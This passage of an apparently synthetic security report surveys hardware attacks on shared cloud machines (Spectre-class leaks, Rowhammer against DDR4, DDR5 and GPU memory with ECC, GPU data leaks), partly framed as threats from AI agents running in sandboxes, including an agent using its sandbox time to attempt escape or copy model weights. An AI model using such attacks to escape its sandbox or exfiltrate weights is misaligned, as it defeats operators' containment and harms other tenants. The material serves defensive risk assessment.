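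Oleksenko and colleagues found four new leaks even though the industry had already spent six years on the problem by 2024, so little can be assumed about any leaks that remain. Random tests like theirs suit this problem because testers don't need a theory of where a leak is. The tests can still miss a leak that requires a rare combination of events or a kind of measurement they don't make, so a clean result would be reassuring but wouldn't prove that there are no leaks.

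Performance is another reason. Clearing all predictions and cached data at every switch would close many routes at once, but the processor would lose much of the speed they provide. Software therefore clears only what known attacks have shown to be necessary, and each new attack adds a little to what it must clear. The network tests for the VMScape fix are a small example of this tradeoff. Kernel developers followed a broad measure with a narrower, faster one for the processors that could use it.

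The right defence also depends on the processor. Oracle's overview of Spectre v2 describes one variant that affects only some AMD processors and has its own remedy. *SpecIBT* (2026), a paper on provably correct defences, notes that protection usually combines compilers, operating systems and hardware features, all of which are very difficult to get right. Attackers have often succeeded because defences were implemented incorrectly, made poor trade-offs between security and speed, or relied on overly optimistic assumptions.

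A fix can fail because the processor instruction it relies on is defective. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) describes an attack between two processes on recent Intel processors. The attack worked because an instruction that should clear all of the processor's stored branch predictions left some in place. The cause was an error in the processor's microcode, built-in software that Intel can update. Several other fixes in this section rely on the same kind of instruction.

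### How safe a patched cloud is

A cloud that installs updates promptly arguably has little to fear from these leaks. Kaspersky considers a real VMScape attack on modern servers unlikely and adds that memory encryption helps. Researchers usually warn manufacturers months before publishing an attack, so fixes tend to be ready by then. The complete attacks are slow and require rare expertise. There are no known reports of criminals using any of the leaks described here. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited its flaw in the previous three years, according to The Hacker News.

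This last point is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an attacker who only reads memory leaves few traces, and the researchers had shown that their attack could evade Cloudflare's detection system while it was running.

The main argument on the other side is that new leaks have kept appearing since 2023. Sovereign Cloud Stack (2023), an open-source cloud project, listed three major leaks from a single summer. In May 2025, VUSec's *Training Solo* added another Spectre v2 variant. Intel issued microcode updates for it, and Linux issued a series of patches. In August 2026, two researchers at MIT got past defences on both Intel and AMD processors with an attack called TONTOU. Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, reports that they read a Linux password file in 18 minutes. Antipov (2026), in *18 минут и пароль root у хакеров*, gives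 the rate as 5.47 bytes a second. AMD issued a fix, while Intel, according to Bada, preferred to pay a bounty.

| Made public | Leak | Processors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Zenbleed | AMD Zen 2 | Sovereign Cloud Stack |
| Summer 2023 | Inception | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 4 | Sovereign Cloud Stack |
| Summer 2023 | Downfall | Intel Skylake to Tiger Lake | Sovereign Cloud Stack |
| October 2024 | Incomplete clearing of predictions | Intel Golden Cove and Raptor Cove | Wikner |
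| May 2025 | Training Solo | Intel and Arm | VUSec |
| August 2025 | L1TF Reloaded | Older Intel | VUSec |
| September 2025 | VMScape | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5, several Intel generations | Semiconductor Engineering, Linux kernel documentation |
| April 2026 | FP-DSS | AMD, including EPYC 7001 | Lutra Security |
| August 2026 | TONTOU | Intel and AMD | Bada |
| September 2026 | Branch Target Reuse | Intel, AMD and Arm | OpenNET |

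The list contains ten leaks in a little over three years, about one every four months, and leaves out the four that Oleksenko and colleagues found. The leaks vary in severity, and several concern the boundary between a process and the kernel, which a virtual machine backs up with a second barrier. But many of the affected machines had every patch available the day before the leak was disclosed. The first Zen processors went on sale in 2017, eight years before anyone published VMScape.

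Secrecy before publication has its own weak points. AMD reserved an official number for FP-DSS in July 2025, but the public did not learn of the leak until April 2026. During those nine months, customers could neither protect themselves nor judge their risk. Open-source fixes can reveal a leak too early, because anyone can read them. The Linux entry for Branch Target Reuse appeared on 25 July 2026 and explained the cause in plain terms, two months before VUSec announced the attack. In that time, a skilled reader could have attacked any server whose owner was slow to update.

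Prompt patching thus protects well against published leaks, but not against those that someone has found and not reported. Given the record of the past three years, it would be rash to assume that no such leaks exist. The different outcomes of L1TF Reloaded at Google and AWS suggest that a provider's other defences can also determine whether a leak exposes anything valuable.

Customers have little chance of checking this themselves. Sovereign Cloud Stack recommends a tool that tests a machine for the known leaks, but warns that when the tool runs inside a virtual machine, it cannot fully determine how well the hypervisor protects guests from each other.

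## Rowhammer in server memory

Unlike the attacks described so far, which only read data, Rowhammer changes data by draining the electric charge that represents a bit in main memory. Updates can close many Spectre-class leaks, but Rowhammer exploits a weakness in the memory chips themselves. The Hacker News reports that researchers who broke the protections of a recent generation of memory in 2025 expect the chips already in use to stay vulnerable for many years because nobody can update them.

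### How one row disturbs another

Each cell of main memory consists of a capacitor, which is either charged or uncharged, and a transistor that controls access to it. The charge leaks, so the machine has to refresh every cell regularly by reading its value and writing it back at full strength. DDR4 memory, which many servers still use, refreshes each cell every 64 milliseconds, and its successor, DDR5, does so every 32 milliseconds.

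The cells in a memory chip sit in rows, and the chip can only open a whole row at a time. Each opening makes the cells in nearby rows lose charge slightly faster. Normally the next refresh restores the charge before any bit changes. If a program makes the chip open the same row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that its bit reads as the opposite value. The next refresh then writes the wrong value back at full strength.

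The processor's permission checks don't prevent Rowhammer attacks, because the attacker's program only accesses its own memory. The damaged row may belong to another program or to the kernel.

Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, discovered that software could deliberately cause bit flips, and found the weakness in most of the memory modules they tested. Seaborn and Dullien (2015), working with Google's Project Zero, showed that this was a security problem with a program that started with no special privileges and used bit flips to gain kernel privileges. *Loaded Dice* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers have since made the effect worse by packing memory cells closer together.

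### Refreshing the rows at risk

The simplest remedy is to refresh all memory more often, but Kim and colleagues found in 2014 that this would either leave some errors or slow the machine considerably.

Memory makers chose a cheaper method for DDR4, called target row refresh. The chip watches for rows that programs open unusually often and gives the neighbouring rows an extra refresh. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that the chip can track only a small number of rows. Someone who works out how it chooses them can find activity that it misses. In 2020 the TRRespass attack got past the protection on about a third of the DDR4 modules tested, and in 2022 the Blacksmith attack got past it on every module tested.

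DDR5 has a more elaborate version of this protection. Jattke (2025), in *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*, measured two DDR5 modules with the protection inactive and found their cells about as easy to disturb as those of DDR4. If that holds for other modules, DDR5 has resisted attacks better than DDR4 because of its protection, not sturdier cells. A newer standard for counting how often each row is opened is not yet available in DDR5 systems.

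### How error correction can store a wrong value

Servers have a second protection in ECC, the extra bits that let memory detect and repair errors. A toy code that stores every bit four times shows how ECC works and where it fails. In this code, 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. Any other combination must contain an error, and the code repairs it by changing it to the nearest valid one. The table shows what happens to a stored 0.

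| Flipped bits | Memory now holds | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | Repairs it to 0000 | Correct value |
| 2 | 0011 | Reports an error it cannot repair | No wrong value, but the machine may halt |
| 3 | 0111 | "Repairs" it to 1111 | Wrong value, recorded as a successful repair |
| 4 | 1111 | None | Wrong value, with no record of an error |

With two flips, the result is equally far from both valid combinations, so the code can only report a problem. With three, it is nearer to the wrong one. In general, if any two valid combinations differ in at least d places, a code can repair up to t flips and also detect up to s, where s is at least t, as long as t + s is less than d. Here d is 4, t is 1 and s is 2.

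Real codes use far fewer check bits than this one. DDR4 server memory has one for every eight bits of data. In such codes, three flips produce a false repair only if they fall in certain positions, and otherwise the code still detects an error. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the same problem in GPU memory, describes this limit for the common type of code that corrects one flip and detects two.

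Engineers designed ECC for accidents such as cosmic rays, which seldom flip three bits in one small block at once. But an attacker can disturb the same block repeatedly until several of its weak cells flip. Many people thought ECC protected servers from Rowhammer until 2018, when VUSec's *ECCploit* showed that bit flips could bypass it completely. That work used DDR3 memory (the generation before DDR4) without target row refresh.

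### ECC.fail on DDR4 servers

Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ECC.fail*, were the first to defeat both protections together on a DDR4 server. They tested 30 server modules made between 2017 and 2022 by SK Hynix, the largest maker of this kind of memory. All 30 showed bit flips on a test board that controls the memory directly, and 24 did so in an Intel server with ECC switched off.

The researchers then switched ECC back on and left the server at its default settings. They made ten attempts while the server was idle and ten while it ran a standard benchmark. In the idle attempts, the first wrong value got past ECC after about 2.5 hours on average, and the server never crashed. During the benchmark, it took about 10.4 hours, and five of the ten attempts ended in a crash.

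Unlike the common type, Intel's error-correcting code can repair any number of flips within a single chip, which keeps a server running when a chip fails. This feature also helps an attacker, because one flip in each of two chips can resemble the failure of a third. The code then "repairs" the healthy chip and produces a wrong value. Two well-placed flips were therefore enough, while the textbook code would need three.

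To show what a wrong value could do, the researchers altered a public key that a program used to check digital signatures. The program then accepted signatures that the real key's owner had never made. A server that uses such a key to control logins could admit an impostor. The researchers demonstrated this on their own program with a 1,024-bit key, while Jattke's tests used 2,048-bit keys.

The attack caused many errors that ECC repaired and the server logged, so an operator who watched those logs might have had hours of warning. Kamadan and colleagues recommend more detailed logging and a lower threshold for alerts until better memory arrives. They told Intel about the attack in January 2025, and Intel considered it out of scope. The researchers did not test memory from Samsung or Micron, or AMD processors, whose protections probably differ a good deal.

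### Phoenix on DDR5

The attack on DDR5 is much faster, but it ran on a desktop computer. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) caused bit flips on all 15 DDR5 modules they tried, which were made by SK Hynix between late 2021 and late 2024. On a machine with an AMD Zen 4 processor and default settings, their program went from ordinary user rights to full control in as little as 109 seconds.

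Jattke, who worked on the attack, reports that ten successful runs, all on one module, took an average of 5 minutes 19 seconds, and the slowest took 17 minutes. The average covers only successful runs, so it does not measure how often attempts fail.

Every DDR5 chip has some built-in error correction, which did not stop the attack. Server modules normally add a second layer like the one in ECC.fail. The researchers also got bit flips on ten DDR5 server modules, but only on a test board, and Jattke leaves the effect of the second layer as an open question. The 109 seconds is therefore not an estimate of how long it would take to break into a DDR5 server.

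Tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix on the test systems but reduced performance by 8.4%, according to SecurityWeek, which also warns against assuming that other makers' DDR5 is safe. According to Kaspersky's *Phoenix*, SK Hynix should be able to correct the flaw fairly easily. That would help buyers of new modules, but owners of existing ones would still have to choose between slower performance and the risk of attack.

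### From a flipped bit to a breach

Most bit flips are useless to an attacker. A flip may hit memory no program is using, or one pixel of an image. If it hits the code of a running program or an address the program relies on, the most likely result is a crash. A 2,048-bit key takes up 256 bytes, so on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, a flip in a random place has about one chance in 250 million of hitting it.

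According to Google, a Rowhammer attacker must be able to cause bit flips reliably, get the operating system or another program to use the vulnerable memory, and ensure that memory holds something that matters for security. The flip must also hit the right bit, but the weak cells are in different places on every module and the attacker can't choose them. Kaspersky notes that missing the target by a bit or two may crash the machine instead of breaching it. On servers, the flips must also get past error-correcting code (ECC) memory.

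The number of modules with usable flips depends on the attack's target. Jattke used a simulator to check whether the flips that Phoenix had caused on each of the 15 modules would suit three known attacks. All 15 modules had flips that could alter the kernel's table of memory permissions, the target of the real attack. Eleven had flips that could weaken a login key in a neighbouring virtual machine, and five had flips that could corrupt the program that grants administrator rights. The search covered only 256 megabytes of each module, so a larger search would probably have found more.

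Tom's Hardware overstated the second of these results, reporting a 73% chance of extracting login keys from a virtual machine on the same server. The 73% is the share of modules (11 of 15) on which the simulation found a suitable bit flip, not the attack's success rate. Nobody carried out the attack, and it would alter a key rather than extract it.

An attacker can also crash a shared server without breaching it. A crash interrupts every customer's work and requires far less precision than taking control. The earlier RAMBleed attack used Rowhammer to read another program's data, including on DDR3 memory with ECC.

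### How common vulnerable machines are

Laboratory tests give very different answers to this question, partly because each covers a small number of modules and researchers know the test machines well. For *FLIPPYRAM*, Heckel, Sayadi and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to test their own computers. They handed out USB sticks at conferences and ran the software in their own institution's computer rooms. Between December 2024 and June 2025 they collected 1,006 sets of results from 822 machines. The table compares their overall figure with those of other tests.

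| Test | What it covered | Showed bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2014 | Memory modules on a test board | 110 of 129 (85%) |
| Seaborn and Dullien, 2015 | Laptops | 15 of 29 (52%) |
| TRRespass, 2020 | DDR4 modules | 13 of 42 (31%) |
| Blacksmith, 2022 | DDR4 modules | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Kamadan and colleagues | DDR4 server modules with ECC off | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Marazzi and colleagues | DDR5 modules from SK Hynix | 15 of 15 (100%) |
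| Heckel and colleagues | Volunteers' and university computers | 93 of 822 (11%) |

The other machines may still be vulnerable despite the low figure in the last row. To cause flips, most of the test programs must first work out how a machine arranges data across its memory chips, and this step failed on 55% of the machines. The programs also suited Intel processors much better than AMD processors, with flips in 15.8% of the Intel results and 1.3% of the AMD results. None of the 83 results from DDR5 machines showed flips, but the study did not include the one tool that had by then succeeded on DDR5.

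Longer tests were more likely to find bit flips, which appeared in 4.7% of three-hour tests, 10.6% of eight-hour tests and 30.7% of 60-hour tests. Test length may not explain all of this increase, because the 60-hour setting was for the institution's own computer rooms, where many machines had similar memory.

The test conditions also favored the attacker, because most volunteers started their computers from the USB stick, which gave the test programs more control over memory than an intruder with ordinary user rights would have. The software only looked for flips and did not attempt an attack. The study's 11% is therefore a reasonable minimum for the share of these machines with memory that software can disturb, but it is weak evidence of how many an intruder could take over. It is even weaker evidence about cloud servers, which were not among the machines volunteers brought to conferences.

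### Attacks between virtual machines

None of the three recent studies crossed a virtual-machine boundary. In ECC.fail, the attacker's program and its target ran on the same server with no virtual machine between them. Phoenix used an ordinary program to take control of a desktop, but its result for a neighbouring virtual machine came from a simulation. The volunteers' tests did not cross any boundary.

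Researchers had already used Rowhammer against virtual machines and cloud environments on older hardware by 2018, as Security Boulevard's *ECC Memory Not Safe from Rowhammer Attack* (2018) notes. The physical effect is the same whether or not the two rows belong to different guests, because a hypervisor controls which memory a guest may access, not the electrical interference between neighboring rows. A virtual machine can make it harder for the attacker to get valuable data into the vulnerable location. That obstacle may be large, but the recent studies didn't measure it.

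### Whether Rowhammer is only a laboratory problem

Phoenix seems difficult to use in practice. Its official vulnerability record, GCVE (2025), lists only a proof of concept and rates the attack as not automatable. Jattke estimates that Phoenix took two person-years of work, including a year spent getting the test board to function. Even after that much work, an attacker might crash the server or fill its logs with errors.

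But much of this work has to be done only once. Jattke's group studied two modules closely, and that was enough for them to cause flips on every other SK Hynix DDR5 module they had. Heckel and colleagues have shown that flips also occur outside the laboratory. Their software found flips without an expert present, on hardware that no researcher had selected, though it automated only the first part of an attack.

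The claim holds up better for a complete attack from one cloud customer to another, which nobody has published against a current server with DDR5 and full ECC. Phoenix didn't have to overcome a server's error correction, and ECC.fail used older hardware and didn't attack from a virtual machine. Combining the two may be very hard, but an operator would be unwise to rely on that, since researchers have overcome each earlier protection within a few years and the memory in a server can't be patched when they do.

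The time available to an attacker also matters to an AI operator. Even on an idle server, ECC.fail took more than an hour, which is the limit for a task on Google's Cloud Run. An agent that keeps the same sandbox for a day would have time for several attempts.

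## Rowhammer in GPU memory

Rowhammer can also flip bits in a GPU card's memory, which is separate from the server's main memory. Researchers first demonstrated this on a separate card in 2025, eleven years after the original discovery of Rowhammer. Early attacks spoiled the output of AI models. By August 2026, researchers had taken control of the host with error correction switched on.

The successful attacks all hit GDDR, the memory used in workstation and consumer cards and in some servers. The main data-centre accelerators, such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, use HBM, which stacks memory chips in layers. The attacks are therefore limited evidence about large AI clusters, though cloud providers also rent out GDDR cards.

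Two barriers should contain a program that runs on a GPU. The first is NVIDIA's driver, which runs in the host's kernel and gives each program its own area of the card's memory. The driver records the permissions in tables that are also stored in the card's memory, so a bit flip can alter them. The second is the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's main memory a device such as a GPU may access. The host needs it because a GPU can read and write main memory directly, bypassing the processor's permission checks.

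### GPUHammer and damaged models

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) attacked an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. With ECC off, a program with ordinary user rights caused eight bit flips in four banks, which are sections of a memory chip. The search for these flips took roughly 30 hours.

One of those flips could ruin a model. Software often stores each of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in 16 bits. Five of those bits hold an exponent, the power of two that sets the number's size. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and can dominate the rest of the calculation. The researchers tried this on five well-known image-recognition models, and a single flip reduced their accuracy by 56% to 80%.

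The attack crossed the boundary between two programs on one card. The attacker and victim had to share the card's memory, as they can when a cloud provider lets customers take turns on a GPU. The IOMMU was irrelevant because the attack stayed within the card. The attacker gained no way to read the model or control the machine, and an operator would probably notice that a model had suddenly become useless.

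### From the card to the host

In early April 2026, three research groups showed that bit flips in GPU memory could do far more damage. Each group used them to alter the GPU's permission tables, which gave an ordinary user's program access to all of the GPU's memory. All three then extended their attacks to the host computer.

*GDDRHammer* also provided the first real evidence of how common the weakness is. Hu, Brown and colleagues found bit flips on 16 of the 17 RTX A6000 cards they tested, but on none of the eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards. The vulnerable cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte. With ECC and the IOMMU both off, an unprivileged program could use a flip to read and write all of the host's memory. This took 63 seconds on average once the attacker had found a suitable flip, but the tests turned up only one to 20 flips an hour, depending on the card.

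In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues caused more than 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and gained administrator control of the host. Their attack, like GDDRHammer, worked only with the IOMMU off, which is the default setting according to Schneier (2026) in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. Many people run coding agents directly on desktop machines of this kind.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary user's program could take full control of the host by attacking an RTX A6000 with ECC off, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU worked as designed, but it had to let the card write to some of the memory that NVIDIA's driver uses, and the driver trusted the data there. Because the driver runs in the kernel, corrupting that data was enough to take over the machine.

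This attack does not require another tenant on the GPU, so a dedicated host would not prevent it. An agent whose sandbox has no GPU could not attempt it.

GPUBreach also did more harm within the card than GPUHammer had, stealing secret keys another program was using in an NVIDIA encryption library and reading the weights of a language model. The slow leaks described earlier would need years to copy a large model. Direct access to the card's memory removes that delay, although the attacker would still need a way to send the weights out of the sandbox.

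They also cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by changing a single instruction in one of NVIDIA's mathematical libraries while it was in the card's memory. An operator who checked the weights for tampering would not detect this attack, because it leaves them unchanged.

Nobody used these attacks to escape from a virtual machine. GPUBreach concerned cards connected directly to a host, including cards that several containers share. It did not focus on virtual GPUs or hardware-partitioned cards, because providers mainly use those arrangements on cards with HBM.

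### GPUThor and error correction

ECC would have stopped all four attacks because their bit flips were rare enough to occur one at a time. But GDDR6 cards leave ECC off by default because it slows the card and uses some memory. GPUBreach found two cloud providers renting out these cards with ECC off, and GPUHammer reports that AWS and Google Cloud let a guest switch it off.

In *GPUThor*, published in August 2026, Lin and colleagues asked whether ECC would hold against a much stronger attack. They tested four NVIDIA workstation cards from one generation and compared their results with published figures for earlier attacks. All figures in the table are for cards with ECC off.

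| Attack | Card | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The highest figure approaches the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that the Blacksmith attack caused in DDR4 main memory.

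The GPUThor paper reports up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer, and Kaspersky gives a range of about 7,000 to 23,000 times. The top of that range compares the new attack on an A5000 with the old one on an A6000. When both attacks ran on the same cards, GPUThor caused between 143 and 2,602 times as many flips. That is still a very large increase, but part of the headline figure comes from the choice of card.

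The gap between GPUThor and the 2025 method was smallest on the A5000 because the 2025 method already worked well there. With ECC off, the 2025 method led to administrator control in about seven minutes on that card, compared with almost 22 hours on the A6000. GPUThor took between 0.6 and 1.2 minutes on all four cards. The A5000 was already highly vulnerable to a published attack, but this was hard to tell from tests on other models.

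The number of flips matters so much because ECC fails only when several land close together. On these cards it appears to protect memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and it can repair just one flip in each. If *n* flips land at random among *m* blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

*n*² / 2*m*

A gigabyte contains about 67 million blocks. At GDDRHammer's 758 flips per gigabyte, the formula gives about one double flip in every 230 gigabytes, several times the memory of any of these cards. At GPUThor's rate on the A6000, it gives about 98 per gigabyte. GPUThor tested half a gigabyte on that card and found 53 double flips, close to the 49 that the formula predicts. Because the number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, a stronger attack could overwhelm ECC without exploiting any new defect in it.

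The researchers then switched ECC on, but only on the A6000 in their own laboratory, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not offer customers the option. In four banks of the A6000's memory, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it changed to a wrong value while reporting a successful correction.

Each detected error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it, and these crashes came about once an hour. The paper assumes that recovery takes 18 minutes, based on a study of data-centre GPUs. With that recovery time, a continuous attack would disable the card for around 5.5 hours a day. Within 18 hours, the card also marked itself as faulty, which can qualify it for replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy.

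The researchers also took control of the host with ECC on. Using the silent error, they gained administrator rights even with the IOMMU on. They could also use errors that ECC had detected, because the card kept running briefly before shutting down, but only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable. Finding a usable error without crashing the card took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

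All the ECC results come from one card, and the result with the IOMMU on depends on one silent error. This is enough to show that ECC and the IOMMU can fail even when used together, but far too little to estimate how often. The A5000 might be an easier target. With ECC off, it had 306 of the 387 double flips across the four cards and both triple flips, but the researchers had no way to test it with ECC on.

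Press reports differ from the paper on several of these results. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) states that the attack took over the host on all four cards with ECC on. The paper supports this only for the A6000, since the four-card results were with ECC off. The Next Web also attributes the 387 double flips to tests with ECC on. Both The Next Web and CyberInsider report one crash every two hours, but the paper gives about one an hour for the A6000 and an estimated one every 20 minutes for the A5000.

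The researchers tested three rented cards inside virtual machines that they controlled, so the "host" they took over on those cards was presumably the virtual machine's own operating system, not the provider's physical server.

### The evidence on HBM accelerators

GPUHammer also tested its attack on an A100 with HBM and found no flips, according to its website. GPUThor tested a stronger attack on an A30, a data-centre card with an older version of HBM, and found no flips in the gigabyte tested. NVIDIA says the same method caused none on the HBM2e devices tested, CyberInsider reports. None of the five studies reports a test on an H100 or any later accelerator with HBM3.

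These results are encouraging, but one clean card is weak evidence about other cards of the same model. If a share *p* of a model's cards is vulnerable, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cards are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single clean card is compatible with up to 95% of the model's cards being vulnerable. The eight clean RTX 6000 Ada cards in the GDDRHammer study lower that limit to 31%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 clean cards. Such samples are expensive because manufacturers solder the memory to the card, so each new test requires another GPU, which can cost thousands of dollars.

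GDDRHammer tested 17 RTX A6000s and found no bit flips on one, though nearly all the others were vulnerable. Someone who tested only that card could have wrongly concluded that this GPU model was safe.

The calculation also holds only if a test would find the flips on a vulnerable card, and the history of these attacks gives little reason to expect that. On the same A4500, the 2025 method found 19 flips and the 2026 method found 18,756. As with DDR5, a card may also pass because its built-in protection is different, even if its cells are just as fragile. GPUThor leaves both explanations open for the cards on which it found no flips.

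Laboratory tests suggest that HBM cells are vulnerable to Rowhammer. The GPUHammer paper cites tests that used special hardware to control HBM2 chips directly. Bits began to flip after a row had been opened about 20,000 times, compared with 139,000 times for DDR3 and 10,000 for DDR4. On GPUThor's four GDDR6 cards, the lowest counts that flipped bits were between 12,300 and 15,800. By this measure, HBM2 is somewhat more resistant than GDDR6 and much less resistant than DDR3, the memory in which researchers first demonstrated Rowhammer. These comparisons are rough because the test conditions differed.

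Tests on a laboratory board can avoid obstacles that a program on a real accelerator has to overcome. The program must work out how the card arranges its memory, open rows quickly enough, and get past both the built-in protection and ECC. Those obstacles may be enough to protect HBM accelerators, but nobody has shown that they are, and researchers overcame similar ones on GDDR6 in 2025.

The newer HBM3 and GDDR7 memories also support error correction inside the chips, but GPUThor predicts that several simultaneous bit flips could still defeat it. This concern is reasonable because the Phoenix attack succeeded on DDR5 chips with this kind of protection. However, GPUThor did not test the prediction on HBM3.

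The Next Web relays a report that the attack could still give control of a host with an A100. The paper says only that if three bits flipped in one block, the A100 could also have a silent error, because it uses the same general type of ECC as the workstation cards. The researchers have not caused any bit flips on an A100. That card can also confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, which would make it harder for an attacker to crash other customers' work.

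An operator of GDDR cards should therefore assume that a program with GPU access may be able to break out, particularly on the four models that GPUThor affected. For HBM accelerators, the evidence is only that researchers have tried to attack a few cards, so far without success.

### How NVIDIA and Google responded

The GPUHammer researchers told NVIDIA about their attack in January 2025. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and, according to IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, published a security notice on 9 July. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that the notice recommended system-level ECC. Some newer cards have ECC inside the memory chips and switch it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

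That was sound advice at the time, since ECC could correct every flip the researchers had seen. But it left cloud providers and customers to decide whether to enable ECC, and GPUBreach still found providers with it off. After the GPUBreach attack was reported to NVIDIA in November 2025, the company replied that it might update the notice.

NVIDIA learned of GPUThor in April 2026 and asked the researchers to keep it secret until 25 August. NVIDIA published a second notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets. It also tells customers to review how they share GPUs and to use data-centre products where they need more assurance. OSG warns that ECC is not a complete remedy and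 that a driver update alone will not solve the problem.

The new advice would stop most of the published attacks. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. "Limit" is more accurate than "block", because GPUThor's silent error led to control of the host with the IOMMU on. The preference for data-centre products is also sensible, although it rests partly on thin evidence about HBM.

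Attackers also need less expertise than before. The code for GDDRHammer and GPUBreach is public, and the code for GPUThor was planned for release on 15 November 2026, so someone attacking an affected card may no longer have to repeat years of laboratory work. The cards' owners cannot replace the memory, and the stronger protections that the researchers recommend would require new hardware.

The GPUBreach researchers also informed Google, AWS and Microsoft, and Google paid them a bounty of $600. The amount is little evidence of how dangerous Google thought the attack was, because the researchers do not give Google's reasons and the weakness is in hardware that Google did not make. The bounty could be small because Google's cloud already had ECC and other barriers in place, or it could equally be small because the reward scheme paid little for faults in other companies' products.

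## Data leaks between users of one GPU or accelerator

A GPU can leak information from one user to another without any bit flips. Most of these leaks reveal only what a user is doing, but a few expose the user's data. What leaks depends largely on how the users share the hardware.

### Four ways to share a GPU

By default, a scheduler gives each program on an NVIDIA GPU a slice of time on the card's computing units, but the programs all share caches, memory and a driver. A program may find data that an earlier one left behind, or detect from its own delays that others are active.

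NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service can also run several programs on a card at the same time by combining their work. This uses more of the card's capacity, but the programs constantly compete for its caches and computing units, and a fatal error in one can crash them all.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), introduced in 2020 with the A100, can split some accelerators into as many as seven hardware partitions. Each partition has its own computing units, part of the card's main cache and its own paths to memory. The partitions still share the connection to the host, and customers who use containers also share the NVIDIA driver.

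An operator can instead give each user a whole GPU. Users then share no hardware inside a GPU, but their GPUs may still share the server's main memory and have direct links to each other.

### LeftoverLocals: memory that nobody cleared

The simplest leak happens when a GPU doesn't erase one program's data before another program starts. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) reports this flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. It affected local memory, a small, fast store for data a program is using heavily. Another user's program could read what remained there without special privileges, even from a different container.

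On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer card, the researchers recovered about 181 megabytes for each question a victim asked a seven-billion-parameter language model. This was enough to reconstruct the model's answer, with some repeated, missing and wrong words. They published no overall accuracy figure. The attacker needed a copy of the same model, so the victim had to be using a public one. The researchers also replaced one routine in the victim's software to simplify the demonstration, though they believed a more complex attack could work without this change.

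Tests of GPUs from seven makers showed no leak on those from NVIDIA, Intel, Arm or Imagination, although Google later found the leak on other Imagination models. NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that their devices were not affected. Academics had found similar leaks on NVIDIA cards years earlier, which may be why NVIDIA's newer cards cleared the memory involved.

Imagination released a fix in December 2023, and Qualcomm issued new firmware for some devices. Apple fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but a laptop with the older M2 was still vulnerable in January 2024. According to its *GPU Memory Leaks* bulletin, AMD began releasing an operating mode in May 2024 that clears the leftover data and stops programs from running in parallel. Some consumer cards still lacked it in July 2025. The mode is off by default because it slows the card, so installing the new driver is not enough to close the leak.

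Sorensen and Khlaaf thought most cloud customers were probably safe, because providers seldom let strangers share a GPU in this way, but they could not confirm it. AMD's bulletin gives some reason for caution, since it lists fixes for data-centre accelerators such as the MI300X, including separate fixes for leaks between virtual machines.

A year later, in February 2025, AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* reported a similar flaw in a different part of the card. AMD's Linux drivers did not always clear the GPU's main memory between programs. Updated drivers fix this, and AMD does not believe the flaw affects products using ROCm, its software for AI and scientific computing.

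Uncleared memory is the most damaging kind of leak in this section because the attacker can read the victim's data directly. It is also the easiest to understand and fix, since the maker only has to erase the memory before another user can read it.

### Contention between separate GPUs

When two programs compete for the same hardware at the same time, the resulting delays can reveal one program's activity to the other, as with processor caches. Clearing memory does not prevent this leak, which can occur even when each program has its own GPU.

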